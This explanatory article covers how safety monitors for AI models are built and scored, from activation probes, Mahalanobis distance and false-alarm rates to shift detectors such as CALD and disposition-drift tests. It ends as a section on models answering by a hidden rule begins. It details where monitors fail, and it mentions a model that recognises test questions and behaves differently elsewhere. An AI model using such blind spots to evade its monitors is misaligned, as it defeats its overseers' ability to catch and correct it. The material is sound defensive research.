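# When Anomaly Detection Is Enough and When a Safety Monitor Needs Labelled Examples

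## Two kinds of detector and how they are scored

A safety monitor is a program that watches an AI system and raises an alarm when the system does something its operators would want to know about. The system is usually a large language model, a neural network that produces text and may also call tools such as a mail client or a web browser. The monitor might flag a reply that helps a user write malware, a lie, or a failed task that the model reports as done. Engineers can build such a monitor in two ways. In anomaly detection, they use examples of normal operation to model what it looks like, then flag whatever departs from it, so they need no examples of the bad behaviour. Alternatively, they can train a classifier on labelled examples to tell bad behaviour from good.

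The choice matters because labelled examples of bad behaviour are hard to get. Accurate, representative labels are often too expensive to obtain, as Chandola and colleagues explained in *Anomaly Detection* (2009), a survey that predates large language models. New kinds of anomaly also keep appearing before anyone has labelled examples of them, and in a field like air traffic safety every example would be a catastrophe. A monitor that worked without bad examples would avoid these difficulties. Whether it can work depends on the behaviour, how that behaviour shows up inside the model, and how many false alarms the people reading the alerts can tolerate.

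### What the detectors read

Either kind of monitor can read a model's input and output text. Many instead read the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Each token (a word or a piece of one) passes through the network's layers in turn, and each layer produces a list of numbers for it, 4,096 of them in several models of moderate size. One can treat this list as a point in 4,096-dimensional space, so a thousand inputs form a cloud of a thousand points.

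Reading a model's activations takes little extra computation, because the model already computes them to answer and only the detector has to be run in addition. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind point this out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They built detectors for requests that seek help with cyber attacks. These were about as accurate as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put detectors of this kind into its public Gemini models.

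Builders fit a label-free detector without any labelled examples of the bad behaviour. They use a reference set of data that they take to be normal, and the detector scores a new input by how far its activations lie from those of the reference set. A reference set that someone has vouched for is usually called a trusted set.

A supervised probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations. The simplest kind is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and flags the input if the sum exceeds a threshold. This sum measures how far the input's activations lie along one direction in the space. There are two common ways to find that direction. The difference of means subtracts the average activations of the good examples from those of the bad ones. Logistic regression starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them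 until the sum, converted to a probability between 0 and 1, matches the labels as closely as possible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two clouds of examples, whereas logistic regression uses every training example. Logistic regression can therefore find a better direction when the clouds are long and thin and the line between their centres is a poor guide to where they separate.

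Probes seem to keep working when a model runs at a different precision or batch size from the one they were trained under, even though its activations change slightly. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), which covers 768 probes, accuracy on prompts never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points across such changes. This result does not show how well probes work when the inputs themselves change.

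### Five grades of information

"Labelled" and "label-free" are the two ends of a scale. What separates detectors in practice is how much their builders know about the behaviour they are looking for, and it helps to distinguish five grades:

1. A reference set only. The builders have examples of normal operation and nothing else.
2. A reference set plus an unlabelled suspect batch. The batch comes from live use and may contain bad cases, but nobody has marked which ones they are.
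3. A reference model. The builders have a second model that they trust, such as the version from before a doubtful round of training, and can compare how the two models process the same input.
4. Labels for a generic concept. The builders have labelled examples of something related, such as true and false statements, but none of the behaviour itself. Contrast pairs, two texts that differ in one respect, belong here.
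5. Labels for the behaviour itself.

The suspect batch is useful even without labels. If the builders rescale the space so that the reference set has a spread of 1 in every direction, any direction in which the batch's spread is much greater than 1 shows something new, and the detector can give that direction extra weight. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that had only a trusted set, which they call "online", and detectors that also had such a batch, which they call "offline". (Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, without having to understand those reasons.) The offline detectors did modestly better on average. In their account, an offline detector suits an operator who is content to collect examples of a behaviour and catch it better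 next time, while an online detector is needed to catch the behaviour when it first appears.

The same experiments included a probe trained on common misconceptions and correct statements, which is a detector with generic labels. Other detectors analysed the tested model using features learned from its original version, before the researchers trained the odd behaviour into it. This is close to having a reference model, but it doesn't compare the two models directly. A good reference model may be more useful than labels for a concept that turns out to have little to do with the problem, so the five grades are not a strict ranking of usefulness.

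A detector fitted only to a reference set of known-normal data still needs labels, because somebody has to have labelled that data normal. Chandola and colleagues therefore class it as semisupervised, between supervised and unsupervised anomaly detection. An unsupervised detector has no labels, so it relies on the assumption that normal cases greatly outnumber bad ones, and it raises many false alarms when that assumption is wrong.

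People can also be wrong when they vouch that a reference set is normal. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) treats such a set as a mixture in which a share η of the data consists of unnoticed anomalies. The larger η is, the more the boundary around "normal" expands to include them. According to the review, training data that people can confidently label as entirely normal are rare. For language models, the vouching may also be hard work. To certify ten thousand transcripts as free of lies, somebody has to be able to recognise a lie in any of them, which is already most of the work of labelling lies.

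### Mahalanobis distance

A label-free detector needs a measure of how far a point lies from the reference set. Ordinary distance is a poor choice, because activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. The usual remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936 in work on the measurement of skulls. It is the distance from the mean of the reference set, measured in units of the reference set's own spread in each direction:

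D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new point, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the reference set. The covariance matrix shows how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, divides out that variation.

Suppose a two-dimensional reference set is centred on (0, 0), with a spread (standard deviation) of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and no correlation between them. The point (10, 0) has D² = 10²/10² = 1, so its distance is 1. The point (0, 4) has D² = 4²/1² = 16, so its distance is 4. The first point is farther from the centre in straight-line distance, but it has the smaller D because a value of 10 on the first axis is common in this reference set and a value of 4 on the second almost never occurs.

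*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied the Mahalanobis distance to the internal features of neural-network classifiers. The method fits one Gaussian to each class, with a shared covariance matrix, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest Gaussian. Detectors for language models often have to use a single Gaussian. The distance uses the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which exists only if the reference set contains more examples than there are dimensions. With fewer examples, builders can first discard the directions in which the reference set does not vary, as Johnston and colleagues did for one of their scores.

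Distance alone is not enough to tell why a point is far from the normal data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* gives the example of a detector fitted to pictures of cats, for which a dog is an anomaly in the strict sense, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a new breed is a novelty. The methods for finding all three are essentially the same. A safety monitor has the same problem, since some departures from normal are harmful shifts, which damage a model's performance, and others are benign shifts, which do not.

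The review also notes that several standard label-free methods implicitly treat anomalies as equally likely to fall anywhere in the space. This is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the anomalies, but a strange assumption about a specific behaviour such as lying. If lying leaves a trace in the activations, it may well do so in the same few directions every time.

### A shift in one direction

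For an idealised case, we can calculate exactly how much worse a detector performs when it doesn't know the direction. The result explains much of what researchers have found in real models.

The standard measure of a detector's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

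In an idealised case, suppose activations consist of 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the bad behaviour shifts the mean along one direction by 3 standard deviations and changes nothing else. If a probe measures exactly that direction, its good and bad scores follow two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 3 apart. The difference between a random bad score and a random good one then has mean 3 and standard deviation √2. The probe's AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

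A distance detector sums the squares of all 4,096 coordinates. For normal inputs, the sum has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. The shift raises the mean by only 3² = 9, so the detector's AUROC is about 0.53, barely better than chance. The sum includes the coordinate that the probe uses, but random variation in the other 4,095 obscures the shift.

The table shows the result for shifts of several sizes. The last two columns show the share of bad cases each detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 5% of normal inputs.

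| Shift (standard deviations) | AUROC, probe | AUROC, distance | Caught by probe | Caught by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 26% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 91% | 6% |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.78 | above 99% | 29% |
| 16.7 | above 0.99 | 0.98 | above 99% | 91% |

The distance detector needs a shift of between 16 and 17 standard deviations to do as well as the probe did at 3. The shift it needs grows slowly with the number of dimensions, doubling when there are sixteen times as many. In 22 dimensions, a shift of 3 standard deviations would give the distance detector an AUROC of about 0.79.

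The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because it assumes the right direction is already known. In practice, builders have to estimate the direction from labelled examples, and an estimate from a few examples points partly the wrong way. In the same idealised space, a difference-of-means probe reaches an AUROC of about 0.75 with 100 labelled examples of each kind, 0.94 with 1,000 and 0.98 with 10,000. Even so, one labelled bad example and one good one are enough, on average, to match the distance detector's AUROC of 0.53.

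An unlabelled suspect batch helps here only if bad cases are common in it. If half the batch is bad, its variance along the shifted direction rises from 1 to 3.25, which stands out. If 1% is bad, the variance rises to about 1.09, and unless the batch is very large, some of the 4,096 directions will show that much excess variance by chance.

Distance is good at finding inputs that differ from the reference set in many ways at once, though it is bad at finding those that differ in only one. A behaviour that shifts 31 independent directions by 3 standard deviations each adds 279 to the squared distance, the same as a shift of 16.7 standard deviations in one direction, and the detector's AUROC is again 0.98.

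Real activations are neither independent nor Gaussian, so the exact figures are only rough, but experiments show the same pattern. Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart normal and anomalous inputs lay in their models by dividing the squared distance between the two centres by the total variance. No detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. The idealised shift of 3 standard deviations has a ratio of 9/4,096, or about 0.002, which is well below the lower threshold. The shift of 16.7 has a ratio of nearly 0.07, towards the upper end of the range where detectors began to succeed.

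A better label-free score probably wouldn't fully solve the problem. *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016) describes it as well known that any test of whether data fit a given distribution has poor power against small departures, except possibly in a finite number of directions. A builder can, however, choose which directions to favour. *Power in High-Dimensional Testing Problems* (2017) discusses a technique that supplements a sum of squares with the largest single coordinate, so that the combined test also detects departures confined to a few coordinates. In the idealised space, a detector that used only the largest coordinate would need a shift of about 6 standard deviations, while the distance detector needs nearly 17. But this works only if the behaviour lines up with one of the coordinates, and there is no particular reason why it should do so when the coordinates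 are raw activations.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better coordinates for a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a short list of active features from a large dictionary, and it is trained so that the original activations can be rebuilt from the list. In some of the models that Chen, Kur and colleagues studied in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), 4,096 activations become 16,384 possible features, of which about 100 are active on a typical input.

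### False alarms and rare events

AUROC is convenient because it does not depend on a threshold, but an operator has to pick one. The operator then needs to know the catch rate, which is the share of bad cases the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of good cases it flags. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use because they flag most of the good cases.

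Chen and colleagues compared a Mahalanobis detector with a supervised linear probe on the activations of Meta's Llama 3 8B, using three collections of unsafe text. The mean AUROCs were fairly similar, at 0.913 for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.972 for the probe. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, the Mahalanobis detector caught 41% of the unsafe cases and the probe caught 90%.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are bad. Suppose a company monitors one million transcripts, of which 100 are bad, with a detector that catches half of the bad ones at a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector correctly flags 50 bad transcripts and wrongly flags about 50,000 good ones, so only about one flagged transcript in a thousand is bad. To get as many true alarms as false ones at the same catch rate, the company would need a false-positive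 rate of about 0.005%.

The share of alarms that are true is the detector's precision. If b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Even with labels, false alarms still far outnumber the bad transcripts found. On the company's transcripts, the ideal probe from the calculation above, with its AUROC of 0.98, finds 91 of the 100 bad ones at a 5% false-positive rate, but it also raises the same 50,000 false alarms. At a stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it finds about 46 and raises 1,000 false alarms. A team of reviewers could handle that many, but the probe would miss more than half of the bad transcripts.

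The problem is often hard to see in published evaluations because their test sets contain a far larger share of bad cases than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous behaviour in AI agents (models that act through tools). In test sets that mixed good and bad cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were bad, and no evaluation varied that share. Abbasi et al. then did so with their own detectors. One of these, a logistic regression that used the tools an agent had called and some general features of its behaviour, had an AUROC of 0.879. With 2% of sessions under attack, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would fall to 0.004.

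The same experiment shows that precision depends on which good cases are used. At the 2% attack rate, precision was 0.117 when the harmless sessions were all ordinary ones, and 0.039 when they were all hard negatives, which are harmless sessions chosen to be difficult to tell from attacks. A false-positive rate means little unless you know which good cases it was measured on, and a detector that looks precise on everyday traffic may do much worse on, say, the work of security professionals.

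Some newer benchmarks account for how rare bad behaviour is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can foresee a model's unethical action before it happens, reports precision at a base rate of 8%, taken from the share of malicious queries among users. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if it catches at least 75% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are true. No model tested met both conditions. A monitor that just meets them would need a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. Most of the behaviours that worry people are rarer than 8%, which makes the precision target harder to meet.

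One practical advantage of label-free detectors is that their builders can set a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate using only normal examples. They score held-out examples from the reference set and put the threshold at the value that 95% of them stay below. The detector will then flag about 5% of normal inputs, provided that live traffic resembles the reference set. Measuring the catch rate or the AUROC also requires bad cases with known labels, so even a detector built without labels needs them before anyone can tell how well it works.

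## Changes in the data and losses of accuracy

Suppose a bank trains a classifier on past loans to predict which applicants will repay. Over the following years the applicants change, and the bank wants to know whether the classifier is still accurate. It has to wait for outcomes to measure this, and Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud. Until then, the bank has only the new applications, so it needs a monitor that can use them to tell a harmful shift from a benign one.

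### Tests that compare old and new inputs

The obvious way to check for a change in the data is a two-sample test, which compares a batch of old inputs with a batch of new ones and calculates how likely such a large difference would be if both came from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as an applicant's income, by finding the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For images or text, engineers first reduce each input to a few numbers, often the classifier's own output probabilities. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) reports that this version can detect several artificial changes to images, such as crops and rotations, with about 200 examples. Another common test, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar inputs are within each batch with how similar they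 are across the two.

All of these tests measure whether the bank's inputs have changed, not whether its classifier has become less accurate. With enough data they will detect a difference of any size, and live data nearly always differ a little from training data. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. Engineers also build some classifiers to withstand particular changes. An image classifier designed to recognise an object anywhere in the frame loses no accuracy when somebody moves the camera, even though almost every pixel changes.

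The tests can also miss harmful changes. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, studied a classifier that flags toxic comments. Their general monitor compares how often short sequences of characters occur in old and new comments, so a new coded insult aimed at one group barely affects it. They added monitors for the rate of attacks on people's identity and for the share of comments that are toxic but get past the classifier. In their experiments, the added monitors caught harmful shifts that the general one missed. But the added monitors use human annotations of the new comments, and in live use they would have to rely on delayed reviews or weaker signals.

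### Why unlabelled inputs cannot settle accuracy

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a better test would not solve the problem. In practice, a monitor could never have both the exact joint distribution of inputs and labels before the change, p_s(x, y), and the exact distribution of inputs afterwards, p_t(x). Even if it did, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data would be identifiable if and only if these distributions, together with any assumptions about the shift, left only one possible p_t(y | x), the probability of each label given the input.

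A classifier's accuracy on new data is the average probability, over the new inputs, that its prediction matches the true label. If two labelling rules both fit all the information available to the monitor but differ on some of those inputs, there is a classifier that is more accurate under one rule than under the other. Working out the accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as working out the best possible classifier for the new data.

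Suppose the bank has two groups of applicants, A and B. The classifier is right for 95% of group A and 70% of group B, and the mix moves from 80/20 to 50/50. Its accuracy before the change is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

If the relation between applications and repayment stays the same within each group, accuracy falls to

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%.

But suppose the rule for group B has changed as well, and the classifier is now right for only 30% of its members. Accuracy then falls to

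0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5%.

(If repayment is a yes-or-no outcome, this would happen if the correct answer flipped for everyone in B.) The applications are identical in the two worlds, so anything computed from them is identical too, including the classifier's predictions, confidence and activations. A label-free monitor must therefore give the same output in both worlds, however many applications it processes.

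Solozobov tested this on 1.37 million loans from eleven years of lending. When he changed only the relation between applications and outcomes, all four of his label-free measures stayed exactly the same in every time window. They could not have changed, because none of them uses the outcomes.

Two standard assumptions about the shift can each make accuracy identifiable again. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Under *label shift*, the mix of labels changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Either assumption allows an engineer to estimate the new accuracy by reweighting old labelled examples. However, Garg and colleagues show that the two assumptions can give different estimates for the same data.

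Suppose 20% of patients are ill, a medical test is positive for 90% of the ill and 10% of the well, and a classifier predicts illness whenever the test is positive. The classifier is right 90% of the time, and 26% of all tests are positive. Now the share of positive tests rises to 50%. Under label shift, half the patients are now ill, and the classifier is still right 90% of the time. Under covariate shift, a positive test still means a 69% chance of illness and a negative one a 97% chance of health, so the classifier's accuracy falls to the average of the two, about 83%. The test results don't show which figure is right, so the clinic has to know whether there is an epidemic or whether, for example, a new batch of test kits gives more positives.

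Estimates can still be useful when the assumption behind them holds. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, finds a confidence threshold where the share of old examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those examples. It then uses the share of new inputs above that threshold as its estimate of the new accuracy. Across a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the threshold still matches the classifier's accuracy after the shift. In the bank's case, it would give the same estimate in both worlds, so the estimate would be wrong in at least one of them.

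### Monitors based on disagreement

Most recent label-free monitors assume that the labelling rule stays fixed and try to distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. Several use disagreement between classifiers. Good classifiers trained on the same data should give the same answers on inputs like the training inputs, and on some others to which they generalise. On inputs less like the training data, a second classifier that fits that data just as well may disagree with the monitored classifier, which gives users less reason to trust the monitored classifier's answer.

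Ginsberg and colleagues turned this idea into a test called Detectron. It trains new classifiers to match the labels on the old training data while disagreeing with the deployed classifier on the new batch as often as possible. A new classifier scores 1 point for each old example it gets right and 1/(n + 1) for each disagreement on a new batch of n inputs. Matching the old labels therefore takes priority. With ten new inputs, disagreeing on all of them adds only 10/11 of a point, which is less than the classifier would lose by getting one more old example wrong. Each later classifier tries to disagree only on the inputs where all the earlier ones agreed with the deployed classifier.

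The test then repeats the procedure on a batch of unseen old data and raises an alarm if the share of disputed inputs is clearly higher in the new batch. Ginsberg and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods, especially on small batches of as few as ten new inputs.

Detectron assumes covariate shift, so it would miss the change in the rule for group B. It also treats disagreement between classifiers as a sign of error, which it need not be. If two classifiers that are equally good on old data disagree about a new input, the training data do not determine the answer, but the deployed classifier may still be right.

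A practical drawback is that Detectron trains new classifiers for every batch and needs the original training data to do so. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records for that purpose. D3M, the monitor that Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, removes this requirement in three steps:

1. *Train.* The engineers give the classifier a Bayesian last layer, which produces a distribution over the scores of each class where an ordinary layer would produce one fixed score.
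2. *Calibrate.* For a batch of held-out normal inputs, the monitor draws many alternative sets of predictions from these distributions. It measures how often each set differs from the classifier's main predictions and keeps the highest rate. Repeating this on many batches shows which rates are normal.
3. *Deploy.* The monitor does the same for each new batch and raises an alarm if the highest rate exceeds, for example, 95% of the normal ones.

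If the inputs have not changed, about 5% of batches will set off a false alarm. D3M provably flags harmful shifts and ignores benign ones, but only under assumptions about both the shift and the true labelling. Garg and colleagues' result implies that any label-free method needs such assumptions.

### CALD, step by step

CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) extends the approach to classifiers that nobody trains for a particular task. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) presented it in *When to Trust a PFN*. A PFN, or prior-fitted network, learns from millions of synthetic tables. To use one, an analyst gives it a table in which some rows have labels and others do not, and it predicts the missing labels in a single pass. Training a second copy to disagree with the first would be far too expensive, so CALD briefly adjusts the network's decoder, the last part of the network, and measures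 the side effects:

1. The operator sets aside an *anchor*, a small set of normal rows with known labels.
2. CALD takes a batch of other normal rows and records the network's predictions for them.
3. It adjusts the decoder for 50 steps with two aims: to predict the anchor's labels correctly, and to move away from the recorded predictions on the batch.
4. It records the network's remaining loss (a measure of error) on the anchor, and restores the original decoder.
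5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on 50 normal batches to learn which anchor losses are normal.
6. For each new batch, it runs the same adjustment and raises an alarm if the anchor loss falls in the lowest 5% of the normal range.

A *low* loss is the warning sign. On familiar rows, the two aims conflict. The network is confident about those rows and uses much the same features for them as for the anchor, so contradicting its own predictions also worsens its performance on the anchor. The aims conflict less on unfamiliar rows, where the network can improve its performance on the anchor while changing its other answers. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the disagreement aim, detection fell to an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on all five datasets tested.

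When the distribution has not changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen alarm level and K is the number of calibration batches. With α = 0.05 and K = 50, the bound is about 7%. In trials without a shift on six datasets, the average false alarm rate was between 6.4% and 6.8%. The bound holds only if the operator fixes all settings in advance. The main benchmark did not meet this condition because its learning rates were chosen using data known to be shifted. Using a fixed learning rate made little difference on average, but it did much worse on one of the image datasets.

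More importantly, the bound limits alarms only when nothing has changed. It does not cover harmless changes, which an operator also doesn't want to trigger alarms.

The benchmark tests this directly on 14 datasets, covering subjects such as loans, heart disease and tissue images. It defines a shift as harmful if accuracy drops by more than about 4.8 percentage points. Seven of the shifts are harmful and seven benign. The rates below are averages of the published results for each group, with every monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate on unshifted data.

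| Monitor | Correct silence on benign shifts | Detection of harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| The model's highest class probability | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CALD with TabICL | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The maximum mean discrepancy test detects nearly every harmful shift, but mostly because it raises an alarm at nearly every shift. One benign shift, in data on adults' incomes, increased accuracy by 9.4 points. The Mahalanobis and discrepancy monitors raised an alarm on it every time, and CALD never did. But on a benign shift in bank marketing data, CALD raised an alarm at least 98% of the time. TabPFN and TabICL are two prior-fitted networks. With TabICL, CALD is the best of the five monitors in the table, though only modestly better than the model's plain confidence.

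Nguyen and colleagues explain why a monitor of this kind cannot be perfect. If the labelling rule is fixed, accuracy changes only when the share of inputs the model gets wrong changes, and without labels nobody knows which inputs those are. CALD responds to changes across the whole range of inputs, so a large shift among inputs the model handles well can trigger it. Similarly, new but harmless writing can trigger detectors of harmful text.

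To reduce these false alarms, Nguyen and colleagues added a second signal, the drop in the model's average confidence, and raised an alarm only when both signals triggered. In a separate test on 15 datasets with TabPFN, the rate of correctly raising no alarm on benign shifts rose from 0.50 to 0.83, while the detection rate for harmful shifts fell from 0.80 to 0.77. On hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, the rate for benign shifts rose from 0 to 1. On the bank marketing data, it stayed at 0.23 because the model's average confidence fell even though its accuracy held up.

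The same results suggest that most of the benefit came from the confidence signal. Averaged over the datasets, confidence alone raised no alarm on 0.76 of the benign shifts and detected 0.97 of the harmful ones, both better than CALD's original signal. Compared with confidence alone, requiring both signals lowered detection by 20 points and raised the share of benign shifts without an alarm by only 7. However, using confidence adds the assumption that the model's confidence falls when its accuracy does, so an overconfident model would suppress true alarms.

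Neither signal helps when the relationship between inputs and labels changes. Nguyen and colleagues scrambled the labels of ten datasets while leaving the inputs alone, which cut accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of them, CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. It rose on the tenth only because the sampling had slightly altered the inputs.

### What a few labels buy

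The bank can't tell which of the two worlds described above it is in from applications alone, however many it has, but a small number of outcomes would be enough. If those two worlds are the only possibilities, twenty labelled cases from group B would distinguish them at least 95% of the time, because the classifier would get about 14 right in one world and about 6 in the other.

A real monitor has to watch for declines of unknown size at unknown times, which takes more labels. *Prediction-powered risk monitoring* makes them go further by having a second model label the rest of the data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. In its simplest form, it estimates the deployed model's error rate as

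A model's error can be estimated by starting with a second model's estimate of the error on unlabelled inputs. The true error on labelled inputs, minus the second model's estimate of the error on those same inputs, is then added as a correction.

Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 10% on the unlabelled inputs and 12% on the labelled ones, where the true rate is 30%. The labels understate the true rate by 18 points, and adding those to the 10% gives a corrected estimate of 28%. This estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, but a poor model makes it noisier, so the full method adjusts how much weight to give the second model.

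The monitor tracks the average error since deployment. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on that average exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance. The operator sets the maximum probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, and this limit holds for any kind of shift. Unlike CALD's bound, it covers benign shifts, because a false alarm here means one raised while the average error is still within the tolerance. The limit assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of current traffic, which would not be true for a bank that sees outcomes only for the loans it approved.

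Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step, and allowed a fairly high 25% chance of a false alarm. In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the average error passed the tolerance at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A monitor with no labels raised no alarm before the test ended.

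One language-model test used a small question-answering model and, from step 200, gave it questions that a larger model had answered incorrectly. The average error passed the tolerance at step 280. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. Prediction-powered monitoring still needed about 500 labels, along with 7,500 unlabelled questions, so the unlabelled questions saved only about 30 labels. Alarms came earlier with a better second model, at about step 450 on average with GPT-4.1, compared with step 509 for the weakest model tested.

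An overall error rate also takes relatively few labels to estimate, but it can be low while a classifier fails badly on a rare class. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, which studies classifiers that return a set of plausible labels meant to include the true one at least 90% of the time. When they moved one such classifier from clip art to photographs, its sets included the true label 98% of the time overall, but only 19% of the time for the worst of the 65 classes.

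To reach 90% in every class without making the sets needlessly large, the classifier needs the right threshold for each class. Han and colleagues prove that old labels and unlimited new inputs cannot supply these thresholds if the shift is unrestricted. With new labels, the number needed per class grows in proportion to

ε⁻² log K,

where ε is the acceptable error in a threshold and K is the number of classes. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels. The factor log K is there because all K thresholds have to be right at once.

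The method needs a minimum number of labels before it can set any useful threshold with a guarantee. It uses one of the observed scores as the threshold, and with m examples there is a probability of 0.9^m that every score falls below the level it needs. On a 60-class dataset of human actions, 95% confidence overall requires this probability to be at most 0.05/120 in each class. That takes 74 examples per class, or 4,440 labels in total. With 79 labels per class, the resulting sets were still more than four times as large as those from an ordinary estimate without the guarantee.

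These figures assume that someone can find examples of each class without searching for them. If one input in a thousand belongs to the class of interest, someone labelling inputs at random would have to label about 74,000 to find 74 examples. When bad behaviour is rare, most of the labelling effort may therefore go into finding examples of it.

### Drift in a model's disposition

Sometimes the model changes while its inputs stay the same, as when a provider updates it or a business fine-tunes it (trains it further) for a special task. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measures how such changes affect a model's *disposition*, its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

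The instrument puts the same questions to two versions of a model and compares how often each gives the answer that Kaplan designated as aligned. Thirty questions test whether a model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't require, and thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions has six wordings. Another 35 are harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model sorts the replies into categories, so people have to define the right answer to each question only once and can reuse it for every model they test.

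Kaplan first checked how much the readings vary when nothing has changed. Each version answered every question twice. On the resources questions, the two sets of answers differed significantly in 2 of 40 cases, about what chance would produce. He then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Thirty questions were enough to detect a drift of about 3 percentage points when the model reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, its answers varied more, and the smallest detectable drift was between 6 and 9 points.

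The measured drift depended heavily on whether reasoning was switched on. When 75% of the medical answers were harmful, the fine-tuned model with reasoning on gave the aligned answer on resources 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, a difference too small to count as drift. With reasoning off, the same model gave it 30 points less often. According to Kaplan, the training had changed the model's disposition, and reasoning kept most of the change out of its answers.

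Readings of the activations did reveal the change. Kaplan used published code that finds directions from example responses to measure how far the activations had moved along a direction associated with power-seeking. At 75% harmful answers, they had moved 71% as far as they did at 100%. But training on *correct* advice alone also moved them along this direction, without making the model's behaviour on these questions less aligned. That shift was about twice as large as the further shift added by the harmful content. Benign shift is therefore a problem for readings taken inside the model too. To interpret them, an operator needs a second version of the model, trained in the same way on harmless data.

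Someone must also choose which dispositions to test, the reasoning setting, the reference model and the aligned answer to each question. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven dispositions showed no significant change, although the score for seeking resources had fallen by about 18 points. Even if these choices are sound, a model that recognises the questions as a test could answer well and behave differently elsewhere. Two judge models rated the questions at 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. Among the questions about seeking resources, those that looked most like a test showed no less drift than the rest, but Kaplan did not test a model that deliberately hides its drift.

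## Models that answer by a hidden rule

A model's output can look right even when the model produced it for the wrong reason. In the standard example, several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. If the model predicts a picture of a diamond, the diamond may still be there, or a thief may have taken it and put a photograph in front of each lens. The predicted pictures are the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the output can't determine whether the diamond will still be there.

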